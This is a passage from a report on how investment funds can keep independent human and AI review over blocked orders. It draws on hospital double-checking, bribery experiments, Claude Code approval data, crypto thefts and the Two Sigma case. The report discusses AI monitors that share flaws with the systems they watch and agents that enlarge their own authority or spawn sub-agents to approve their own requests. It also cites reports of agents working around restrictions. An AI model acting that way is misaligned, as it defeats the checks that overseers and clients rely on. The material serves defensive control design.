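Suppose that 60 of every 100 bad orders come from faulty data that both models read. If the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 64 bad orders get through. A third model that reads the same data could catch only the four that didn't come from the faulty data. If the reviewer instead had accurate data of its own and missed 10% of all bad orders, only ten would get through.

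The models can also share flaws. Ang and colleagues warn that if all their portfolio agents and the agent that combines their work use the same language model, their errors may be correlated in ways that peer review can't fully detect. Twenty-one methods that look diverse could then amount to "a single hidden bet". The risk is greatest where language models exercise judgement, because ordinary code does the portfolio calculations. Ang and colleagues suggest using models from several developers and rerunning the analysis with a different family of models for each group of methods. Certavixx similarly says that AI monitors provide little real challenge if they share models, data or dependencies with the systems they watch.

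The best reply is that the reviewer can work from different information. The fund can give the second model the order without the first model's explanation and have it get the holdings directly from the custodian and notices of share splits from the exchange. Ordinary code can make many of these comparisons, leaving the second model to read the derivative contract or the client's letter. Using a different developer's model helps too, but separate data probably matters more, since even a very good model can't spot a share split missing from its only source.

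A reviewer also needs the power to stop an order. In the March run of *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, the agents ranked one portfolio 19th out of 21, but the agent that made the final decision gave it the largest weight, 11.1%. The vote was designed to screen portfolios and expose disagreement, not to set the weights. But a fund that wants a reviewer to block trades can't let another agent override the reviewer's objections.

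GOLDAi raises the separate problem that using AI to monitor AI doesn't settle who has the authority to approve an action. A fund can avoid this problem by letting the second model refuse orders or refer them to a person, but never release them. The fund may then miss some good trades because of the model's mistakes, but those mistakes alone can't send a blocked order to the market. If the model refuses 360 of 400 blocked orders and refers the other 40, a human approver is back to four hours of work a day. But each of those 40 requests will arrive with a model's endorsement, which makes it easier to approve them without reviewing them.

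## Whether a second approver catches bad decisions

A second approver is worth the delay only if they stop bad orders that the first person would have let through. Supporters of the dual-channel design expect second approvers to stop many such orders. Supporters of a strict limit expect them to give in to pressure, and people who would leave the decision to software expect their attention to lapse.

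Most of the evidence comes from outside finance. Researchers have studied double-checking in hospitals, economists have run experiments on pairs of officials, and a software company has tested how well people review requests from an AI agent. One small study concerns a trading system.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

If two approvers each wrongly pass one bad order in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only 1% of bad orders. But some orders are harder to judge than others, so the second approver is more likely to pass a bad order if the first one did.

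Let *p* be the chance that each approver passes a bad order, and let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both pass it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the result for independent approvers, and the second adds the errors they share. If we score each approver 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *ρ* gives the covariance, which measures how much the two scores move together. With *p* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, the formula gives 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%.

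| Correlation between errors | Bad orders that both approve | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses slightly more bad decisions than a single approver who misses 5% of them. A fund might therefore gain as much by giving one approver better data and more time as by adding a second.

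Correlation between the approvers' errors also reduces the number of good orders lost by adding a second check. If each approver wrongly refuses one good order in ten, the fund loses 19% of its good orders when their errors are independent, but 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5, because the approvers more often refuse the same orders.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but people may look less carefully when they know someone else will look too. If each member of the pair missed 20% of bad orders for this reason, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, then 12% would get through, compared with 10% for one careful approver who misses 10%.

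### Double-checking in hospitals

In many hospitals, two nurses must check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. This resembles part of releasing a blocked investment decision, because a second person compares a proposed action with a written record, usually in a few minutes and in the middle of other work.

There is surprisingly little evidence that a second check reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*,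 agreeing that good studies are scarce but defending the judicious use of independent checks. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that, in a simulated care scenario, double checks caught more errors than single checks but still missed many.

The results may be weak partly because the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital giving 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. For 92.5% of the doses they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other.

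Where the hospital required a double-check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high when nurses did one as when they didn't (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the true effect could be a moderate benefit, nothing or a slight harm. Where the check was optional, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high for those doses (0.54 to 0.95). Nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful anyway, which could explain some of that difference. The average check took 6.4 minutes.

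A fund could easily build a primed check by accident, giving the approver an answer before they have checked the records. If the release request includes a resulting holding taken from an outdated position file, an approver who starts from the custodian's records will probably find the mistake, but one who starts from the request could simply accept the figure.

A randomised simulation published in March 2026 compared single checks with independent double checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals used both methods on sets of medicines with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%.

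A single check in this trial missed 33.7% of errors, so two unrelated checks would have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which the formula converts to a correlation of about 0.49. The correlation reflects both shared mistakes and reduced effort, and the trial found signs of both less effort and less benefit among newer nurses. Nurses with under five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair.

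Experienced nurses caught more errors with double checks (82.5%) than with single checks (63.2%). Early-career nurses caught 67.0% with double checks and 73.0% with single checks, a difference that could be due to chance. A fund might therefore gain little from a junior deputy who covers for the usual approver during holidays.

The hospital studies are a better guide to how well an approver will check facts than to how well they will judge exceptions. A nurse can usually tell whether a syringe is correct by comparing it with a chart, and a risk officer can check a share count, a price or a derivative contract in the same way. But no comparable record shows whether a company deserves an exception to a 5% limit.

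*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, notes that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. A fund that counts completed approvals will know that its approvers responded, but not how many bad orders they would have caught.

### Experiments on the four-eyes principle

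Economists call it the four-eyes principle when two people must approve a decision. Organisations recommend it to prevent corruption as well as error, on the theory that one honest approver is enough to stop a dishonest deal.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested this theory with 192 participants in Munich. Some played bribers, who could send money to an official. An official who accepted the money could do the briber a favour, which paid the briber 16 units but cost the official four and the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes.

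In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. The two first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs completed it 47% of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If two officials had each decided independently at the single-official rate, both would have agreed roughly 6% of the time.

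Correlated errors can't explain this result, because under the formula even a correlation of 1 would only raise a pair's failure rate to that of one person. Deciding together must have changed how people behaved. After analysing the votes and chat messages, Schickora concluded that pairs were better at working out how to profit from repeated deals, and that the profit motive displaced concern for the public.

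Other experiments had mixed results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the two decision-makers on the briber's side. Adding the second decision-maker had no effect when people played once, but led to smaller bribes when they played repeatedly. In experiments where people could lie about a dice roll for money, pairs lied at least as much as individuals, even when the experimenters told one member to monitor the other and paid that person separately.

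In Schickora's experiment, both officials gained from the deal and could discuss it before deciding. A portfolio manager and a colleague on the same bonus scheme are in much the same position when they consider a blocked purchase. A risk officer is in a different position if their pay doesn't depend on the trade and they answer before talking to the desk. The experiment supports the dual-channel design's separate reporting line more than it supports a second signature, although the dice result suggests that separate pay may not be enough.

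These games were also short and played for small sums. Schickora's participants earned about €14 on average, and none risked their career or a regulator's fine. The results give good reason to doubt that requiring two signatures prevents misconduct, but they don't show how often a risk officer would collude.

### Approving requests from AI agents

Reviewing requests from software brings two further problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a recommendation because it came from a computer. Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many routine requests that they stop reading them. Both can occur without AI, as they did in 2022 when a Citigroup desk escalated none of its 284 alerts.

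The most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default it used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether an action may proceed (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic reported that users at the time accepted 93% of permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and that by August they accepted 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

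If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

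The published totals also show what would have happened if the tester and the classifier had both needed to agree.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, and adding the human testers would have reduced that to 110. The testers added little mainly because they missed so many commands themselves. Their misses were almost independent of the classifier's, with a correlation of only about 0.09. A fund therefore needs to know how often its approver catches bad orders, as well as how independent the approver is.

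Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. A fund's approver might see four requests a day instead of fifty in a session, and knows that a check has already blocked each order. A risk officer's figure is probably far higher than 13.6%, but funds that send their approvers long queues may see a similar decline over a session.

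People also avoid being asked for approval. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The equivalent at a fund is a standing permission for a trusted model, which Article 15(6) rules out.

Evidence on automation bias in high-level decisions is thinner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The report doesn't give the rate at which people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent influenced them.

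### A trading agent with and without human approval

AllPath, the personal trading agent Zhang describes, is the closest of these cases to an automated fund. Since August 2026 it has traded American shares and options at live prices with simulated money. Ordinary code monitors the market and applies written trading rules. Each night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to those rules, so most of the approvals concerned the agent's strategy rather than individual orders.

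For two and a half weeks, every change needed approval from the system's only operator. For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. Changes from the operator's chats with the agent still needed approval.

| What was proposed | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly rule changes, 11–27 August | Operator, after code checks | 4 approved, 2 vetoed |
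| Nightly rule changes, 27 August–2 October | Code checks alone | 56 applied, none rejected |
| Rule changes from chats, 28 August–2 October | Operator, after code checks | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |
| Stock orders in the approval queue, 10 August–28 September | Operator, after code checks | 11 approved, 1 rejected |

The operator's first six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, ranging from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours over a weekend. At least half of those requests would have expired under a fifteen-minute deadline like the one in Schrock's example. The automatic changes took effect within about two minutes.

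One of the four approved changes fixed a serious mistake. A strategy for Nvidia shares capped one stage of buying at a weight of 12, meaning 12% of the portfolio, but its target weight was a decimal, 0.2 for 20%. Because 0.2 is less than 12, the cap could never stop a purchase. The agent, not the operator, found the mistake during its nightly review and proposed the correction, which the operator approved.

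The two vetoes were disagreements about the market. Share prices had risen above the levels at which the rules allowed buying, so the agent proposed buying closer to the current price, and in one case also raising the caps on position size. Both proposals passed every code check. The operator refused them, believing that semiconductor shares move in cycles and that the price would come back down. The vetoes show that a person can bring in a view the model lacks, but Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so we can't tell whether that view was right.

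Under automatic approval, the agent added 19 rules and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the removals were of one options rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. Zhang warns that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. For a fund, the delay would matter either way, because deleting a bad rule doesn't undo the trades it has already made.

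The code checks rejected none of the proposed changes. They kept outdated drafts from overwriting newer ones and prevented the agent from expanding its own authority. In live operation, code also caught an invalid price from a data feed and sent a person an analysis it couldn't read.

The operator found the failures that had passed every check. All four live strategies were once in draft status for days with their stop-losses inactive, while every screen looked normal. Another time, the broker's system replied without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, which used up five one-time rules on trades that never happened, and the operator noticed while reading the journal. Neither problem produced a request for approval, so a second approver who only answers requests would have missed both. This strengthens the case for also having people inspect a sample of ordinary activity.

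The agent recorded in a note to itself that approval delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes were also causing trades in volatile shares to miss their intended prices. One rule was meant to sell above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038.

These results cover one system over seven and a half weeks. The only human approver was also the paper's first author, no real money was at stake, and market conditions changed between the two periods. Two vetoes in six decisions are consistent with a long-run veto rate from about 4% to 78%. Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer, and with only twelve orders in the queue, the study provides very little evidence about releasing blocked trades.

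### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence supports having the approver assess the order before seeing the recommendation. Independent double checks helped experienced nurses in the 2026 trial, whereas primed checks showed no clear benefit in the hospital that Westbrook and colleagues observed. Anthropic found something similar with its classifier, which is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at detecting when the agent had overstepped. That test covered only 52 actions and used a model as the reviewer, so it is at best suggestive for human approvers.

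A fund can build this order into its release system. The approver first sees the proposed trade and the second channel's own data, works out the resulting holding and enters a provisional decision. Only then does the system show the model's reasons. The approver may change their decision, but the system keeps both versions on file. Release software can withhold the explanation automatically, whereas hospital policies depend on nurses keeping information to themselves. The software can't stop the portfolio manager from phoning the approver, so the fund also needs a rule about contact before the provisional decision.

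Planted test cases are the best way to check whether an approver is paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people override. They cite American airports, where security staff see fake weapons on live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results. They found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who back up AI monitors at leading AI companies.

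The tests may also improve performance. People are more likely to overlook things they rarely see. Airports use the fictitious weapons partly so that screeners see threats more often and get immediate feedback. It is unknown whether tests would improve performance with blocked orders.

When a fund tests an approver with planted orders, the gateway to the broker must reject those orders even if the approver signs them. Some planted orders should be good ones, because an approver who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The fund also needs enough bad orders to estimate the approver's catch rate precisely. An approver who catches 18 of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

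Research on airport screening suggests that it takes about 100 test images to measure a screener's performance reliably. A fund with four requests a day could plant one test for every ten real requests and reach 100 tests in a year. A fund with one request a week would need separate practice sessions, and its approvers would know they were being tested. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in real work.

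If both approvers judge the same planted orders, the fund can also estimate the correlation between their errors. Suppose each wrongly approves 10 of 100 bad orders. If the two sets of 10 share only one order, the approvers' errors are roughly independent. If they share five or six, the correlation is about 0.5, and the fund should look for the file, screen or assumption that misled both approvers.

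Sending people fewer requests should help, because the testers' performance fell during a session. But even near the start they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so a shorter queue won't make an inattentive approver reliable. It is more useful for freeing up time for the first two remedies. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its March classifier missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping. A fund could likewise let software refuse the routine cases and give its most experienced approvers more time for the few that remain.

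The tests also need repeating when the model changes. Erpenbach notes in *Board Oversight of AI* that a provider's routine update can alter how a system behaves without triggering a new review. An approver who has learned to recognise the old model's mistakes, such as a missed share split, may be much worse at spotting those the new model makes.

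## Whether one person or model can control both channels

An approver who scores well on planted orders gives the fund little protection if someone else can answer in their name or decide what appears on their screen. A fund can test whether its two channels are separate by checking, for each person, model and computer account, whether it could get a blocked order to the market without anyone else's independent agreement. Some people who could do this never approve orders themselves, such as the administrator who resets passwords or the manager who picks the deputy approver.

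### Credentials and reporting lines

An administrator who can reset both approvers' accounts has much the same power as someone who knows both passwords, even if the fund forbids sharing passwords. Keeping the signing key on the approver's device, as in Schrock's design, avoids this problem until the approver loses the device, because whoever registers the replacement could register their own device instead.

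Crypto exchanges have a similar problem with customers' withdrawals. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) warn in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that shared administrator credentials, approval software or recovery secrets can turn services that look separate into a single point of failure. A fund can give the two channels different administrators and suspend an approver's right to sign for a day after any reset, so that the real approver has time to notice.

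In March 2022, attackers took about $615m from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving crypto between blockchains. Several computers, called validators, jointly approved the bridge's withdrawals. Yavas and Brömme (2026), in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3*, conclude that a single line of attack could succeed because the operator had concentrated the validators' keys.

Attackers may also bypass the approvers. Randall (2026), in *Binance hack*, reported the theft of about $6.3bn from the exchange Binance in October 2026, the largest crypto theft so far. According to *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026), Binance's preliminary account is that the attackers reached its signing systems from outside the normal withdrawal process. By the end of October, Binance had found no evidence of leaked private keys but was still investigating. A fund's equivalent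 of those signing systems is its gateway to the broker. The test should cover every account that can send orders to the gateway. The risk of a bypass is also another reason to verify approvals there.

Separate logins don't help much if both approvers answer to the same person. Suppose the founder of a small fund is both its chief executive and its portfolio manager. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive looks independent on the organisation chart, but the founder proposes the trades, sets the officer's pay and can dismiss the officer. Directors who don't help run the portfolio could decide the officer's pay and dismissal instead. The officer also needs a way to reach those directors without going through the founder.

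### The Bybit theft of February 2025

Several approvers can also fail together if they all rely on one screen. On 21 February 2025, the crypto exchange Bybit was moving ether, a cryptocurrency, from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet, in what it described as a routine, scheduled transfer (Bybit, 2025). The offline wallet was a multi-signature wallet, which sends nothing until enough authorised people have signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the requirement at three or more signers.

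The signers used a web interface from an outside provider, Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the interface so that it behaved differently only when Bybit was about to send a transaction from the offline wallet. The signers saw the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

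The signatures were genuine and the cryptography worked. A rule requiring ten signers would have produced ten signatures, because every signer would have relied on the same false display.

Accounts differ on how much the signers were at fault. Andrew Fierman of the analytics company Chainalysis says in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the separate hardware device that holds the signing key. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful review could have prevented the theft, but they point out that the crucial data were not in a form people can read and that Bybit had previously approved a similar, legitimate transaction. Yavas and Brömme blame the approval process, which gave signers no independent way to check what they were signing. This last explanation is the most useful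 to a fund. A separate second display doesn't help an approver decide if it shows them a long string of code.

Suppose the example fund's portfolio manager and risk officer both use the trading system's screen. If the screen shows a €6m purchase while the system sends one for €60m, both will approve the wrong order in good faith. This can happen without an attacker. In 2022, a missing price gave Citigroup's trader a misleading total. The second channel has to build its display from the order that will go to the broker, not from the trading screen, and describe that order in plain terms. If the second channel can't interpret part of an order, it should hold the order. Syed and colleagues apply that rule to withdrawals with unknown or ambiguous effects.

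Position data from the custodian may be older than the trading desk's. The custodian's records may show last night's €18m holding while the desk's file already includes this morning's €4m sale. If every such difference stops an order, staff will soon learn to ignore the differences. The second channel can avoid most of them by subtracting the broker-confirmed sale from the custodian's closing position, which gives €14m without using the desk's file.

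Software that did not rely on the signers' screen might also have stopped the Bybit transaction. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each signed transaction with a fixed policy before it goes out. The policy could be very short for a wallet that normally only tops up another wallet. Bybit had an AI system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals, but Communications of the ACM reports that the altered interface was probably outside its scope.

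### Limits and the list of approvers

Bybit's signers thought they were approving a payment, but they approved a change in who controlled the wallet. The same signatures were enough to authorize either action. Syed and colleagues would prevent this by giving administrative changes a separate approval path, so that the credentials for a routine withdrawal can't change the wallet's software, owner or signers.

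The credential that releases one order shouldn't be able to raise a limit or change the list of approvers. If the risk officer could raise a limit alone, nobody would need to approve later orders that fell within the new limit. Raising a limit should therefore take two people, neither of them from the first channel. One person can reasonably be allowed to lower a limit, because lowering it by mistake usually makes the fund miss some good trades rather than take a large loss.

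Limits can also rise by accident. Suppose the firm cuts the issuer limit from 6% to 5% in March, then restores the system in April from a February backup. The limit is then 6% again, though no one approved an increase. Syed and colleagues require a policy history that only moves forward, so that restoring an old copy of the system can't bring back an old policy. A fund could number each version of its limits and have the gateway reject any version older than the last one it used.

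Whoever appoints the approvers can control the second channel without handling any orders. Even if the fund's policy selects the approvers for each request, as in Schrock's design, whoever writes the policy has this control. If the head of trading can add an approver at 10:05, that person could release an order that the usual approver had been questioning since 10:00. Only directors or the head of risk should be able to appoint approvers, and a new appointment should apply only to requests made after it takes effect. The system should also notify the existing approvers of each appointment, since they are the most likely to spot an odd addition.

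The list of approvers matters more when the rule is "any two of five". If two of the five work in trading, those two can release an order without the risk function. Syed and colleagues require every group that can authorise a withdrawal to include someone who verifies it independently. A fund can meet that standard by requiring one approver from trading and one from risk.

A cap on total releases limits the damage if both channels fail. Syed and colleagues tested such a cap in a small program with made-up withdrawal requests. The program rejected all 1,200 invalid requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. It also stayed within a 100-unit budget in all 20 trials in which 64 requests arrived at once. When the researchers compromised the part that certifies customers' instructions, malicious requests passed, but the separate budget still limited the total released. The test involved no real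 customers, signing or blockchains, so it supports the design's logic more than its security in use.

For a fund, the budget might be €10m of released orders a day. The people who can approve a release must not be able to increase the budget. The reset period matters as much as the amount, because a €10m budget that reset every hour would let the fund release €80m in an eight-hour day.

### Two Sigma and the power to change a model

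Someone who can change the model may not need the second approver to release a decision. In January 2025 the investment manager Two Sigma settled SEC charges over weaknesses in the models it used to invest clients' money. The SEC found that employees had recognised the weaknesses in or before March 2019, but that Two Sigma didn't address them until August 2023. It also found that the firm had no adequate written policies to deal with them and failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

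Two Sigma repaid $165m to the affected funds and accounts. Its two affiliated firms agreed to penalties of $45m each, without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules, so the $90m in penalties was not for the model failures alone.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, a Two Sigma model developer secretly changed at least fourteen models so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while claiming that their forecasts were unique. As a result, Two Sigma allegedly traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, costing certain clients at least $165m.

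Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that the developer changed the models' parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model turns data into forecasts, after the firm had approved and released the models. The developer allegedly received about $23m in pay for one year as a result, and allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm discovered the scheme. The developer was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025.

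Parameters can matter as much as orders. Suppose the example fund averages the forecasts of two models and puts 1% of its value into a company for each percentage point by which it expects the shares to beat the market. The first model predicts 4% and the second predicts 0%, so the average is 2% and the fund buys €8m of the shares. If someone changes the second model to copy the first, the average becomes 4% and the fund buys €16m, because it has counted one forecast twice. The position is still below the €20m limit, so the order passes the pre-trade check and doesn't go to the second channel.

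If the second channel uses an AI reviewer whose settings are kept in the same store, the same person could change the reviewer too. They would then control both channels without having permission to send or approve any orders.

A firm can tie its approval to one exact version of a model, much as it can tie an approval to one exact order. It can record a hash of the model's code and parameters at approval, and the trading system can block any version with a different hash. The developer can still propose a change, but someone whose pay doesn't depend on the model has to approve it, and only a separate release process can write it to the live system. Risk staff can also monitor how closely the models' forecasts agree. If two models' forecasts used to differ but are now nearly identical, someone should find out why, even if every order is within its limit.

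The delay of more than four years matters as much as the weakness itself. The developer's alleged changes began in November 2021, at least 32 months after employees had recognised the problem. Bloomberg's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) quotes a filing in which the developer blames the firm's poor controls on a dispute between its two founders. The developer has an interest in blaming someone else, so this is weak evidence about Two Sigma. But a firm can divide authority so thoroughly that nobody has the power to fix a known fault, so it needs to name one person who must do so by a fixed date.

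### Who triggers the escalation

An independent approver can judge only the orders that reach them. In the dual-channel design, the pre-trade check sends the approver any order that breaks a limit. In other arrangements, the model determines when people step in, for example by reporting low confidence.

Shankar Siva, a governance and risk adviser, criticised triggers based on a model's confidence score in a July 2026 response to the FSB consultation. He describes the score as the system's testimony about itself, and argues that "a system that is confidently wrong will not summon its own supervisor". For example, a model that mistakes the lower share price after a split for a bargain could have high confidence in its forecast, so a low-confidence trigger would not send the decision to a human.

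Siva says firms should ask whether the trigger, the overseer's information and the power to interrupt are each independent of the system. If any of them isn't, he says, the firm should treat the arrangement as part of the system, not as oversight of it. The example fund would fail this test if the check used the model's own estimate of the holding, if the approver saw only the model's summary, or if the stop button only sent the model an instruction to stop. A button that cancels the credentials the broker accepts would work whatever the model did.

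Siva offers an argument but no measurement. The argument still leaves a use for confidence scores, since a low score can be a good reason to look at an order that breaks no limit. But the fund shouldn't let a high score cancel a review that the check would otherwise require.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) builds the same separation into its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposed system for applying legal instructions to AI agents as they act. A checking program outside the agent evaluates each proposed act and decides whether to escalate it. The agent can't create, suppress or bypass an escalation. If a person approves, the checking program carries out only the exact act that the person saw.

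An agent should not control when it asks for help, because it could send a request when the usual approver is at lunch, or send so many that the approver stops reading them. Under AULA, the agent's governing instructions set a rate of escalation, and a flood of requests narrows what the agent may do or brings in a second approver. A fund can still use the model's confidence score as one input to the check, as long as the check's result determines the outcome.

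Blycha and colleagues have not yet validated AULA with data, and they accept that it can't guarantee the quality of a person's review. AULA's independence also depends on who writes the conditions for escalation. If the portfolio manager can edit them, the trigger is part of the first channel, even though a separate program runs it.

### Stopping a model from enlarging its own authority

A model that can't approve an order might still be able to change the settings that require approval. Some of those settings are permission fields, which record what the model may trade, its limits and who decides on exceptions. A fund can freeze these fields so that the model can read them but nothing it produces can change them.

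The hard part is deciding which settings count as permissions. AllPath's checks barred the agent from expanding its own authority, but still passed a proposal to raise the caps on position size. A fund's cap on position size is a limit, so it belongs among the frozen fields. The model can have more freedom with settings that affect which shares it prefers, as long as the fund keeps the approved version of each.

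The model also must not approve its own requests, and comparing identifiers won't prevent this if the model can create a second agent with a different identifier. In AULA, a new agent's credentials derive from those of the agent that created it and can't exceed them, and cancelling the creator's authority also cancels the new agent's. A fund can use these links between agents to reject any approval from an agent that shares an ancestor with the proposer.

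One model can also reach both channels by accident. A busy risk officer might ask an AI assistant to summarise a release request and draft a reply, without knowing that the assistant runs on the model that proposed the trade. The assistant and the trading system could then share a blind spot, despite having different names and perhaps different vendors. AULA allows the governing instructions to require a different model for the checking side. A fund's risk function should choose its own AI tools and know which model each one uses.

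Blycha and colleagues also expect a learning component to study how the responsible person decides cases. It may narrow the agent's authority or request another approval, but it can never widen that authority. A component that is wrong or colludes with the agent could therefore let through an act that the written rules allow, but not one they forbid. Its power to narrow authority also needs limits, because an overcautious component could make a firm break a contract. At a fund, it might block a hedge.

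A person can still widen the agent's authority. If they always approve a certain kind of act, the learning component can propose a rule that lets the agent perform such acts without asking. This would save time if the approvals were careful, but an approver who had stopped reading the requests would leave the same record. That approver could accept the rule without reading it too, and the agent would then stop asking about those acts. A fund should test the approver with planted orders before it treats their past approvals as evidence for a wider permission.

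In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported cases of their AI agents working around restrictions, which is another reason to keep these rules out of the model's reach.

### Holiday cover, delegation and emergency access

Most separations lapse for ordinary reasons, such as when someone goes on holiday and a colleague who can keep the work going takes over. The table shows how this might happen at the example fund.

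| Power | Ordinary week | Holiday week |
|---|---|---|
| Request a release | Portfolio manager | Portfolio manager |
| Approve the release | Risk officer | Head of trading, as deputy |
| Supply the position data | Risk staff, from the custodian | Trading desk, from its own file |
| Raise a limit | Heads of risk and compliance together | Head of compliance, using both logins |
| Name another deputy | Head of risk | Head of trading, by email |

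Each change might seem sensible to the person who made it, but together they let the head of trading supply the data, approve the release and choose who else may approve. The head of trading also supervises the portfolio manager. The head of compliance can raise a limit alone. The system would still record two validly signed approvals for every release.

The fund should repeat its test on the holiday rota before the holiday starts, counting each person's own powers and those of the people they supervise. If no suitable deputy is available, blocked orders should stay blocked until someone returns, except for trades that the check can confirm will reduce risk.

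Adding deputies improves the chance of an answer but gives an attacker more accounts to try. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of each approver's account, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker controls enough accounts to approve a release is 0.01% if it needs both of two named approvers, and about 0.1% if it needs any two of five. A deputy whose account works only on the days they are covering adds much less risk than one who can approve all year.

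When an approver delegates a decision, the substitute may not have the authority to make it. Blycha and colleagues compare this problem with a common-law rule that an agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's consent, because the principal chose that agent's judgement. An approver who gives a colleague their password has delegated a decision that the firm entrusted to the approver personally. The firm's policy should name deputies in advance, require that they have their own credentials and state which orders they may release.

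Chat tools make informal delegation easy. Blycha and colleagues describe a system that lets a team member use the workplace chat service Slack to approve an AI agent's request for more permissions. They think this may be adequate for low-risk acts within one organisation, but probably not for high-risk ones, because the message may not show whether the approver had the authority to agree. At a fund, anyone in the trading chat might answer a request meant for the risk officer. The chat could notify the officer, but the officer should answer through the release system.

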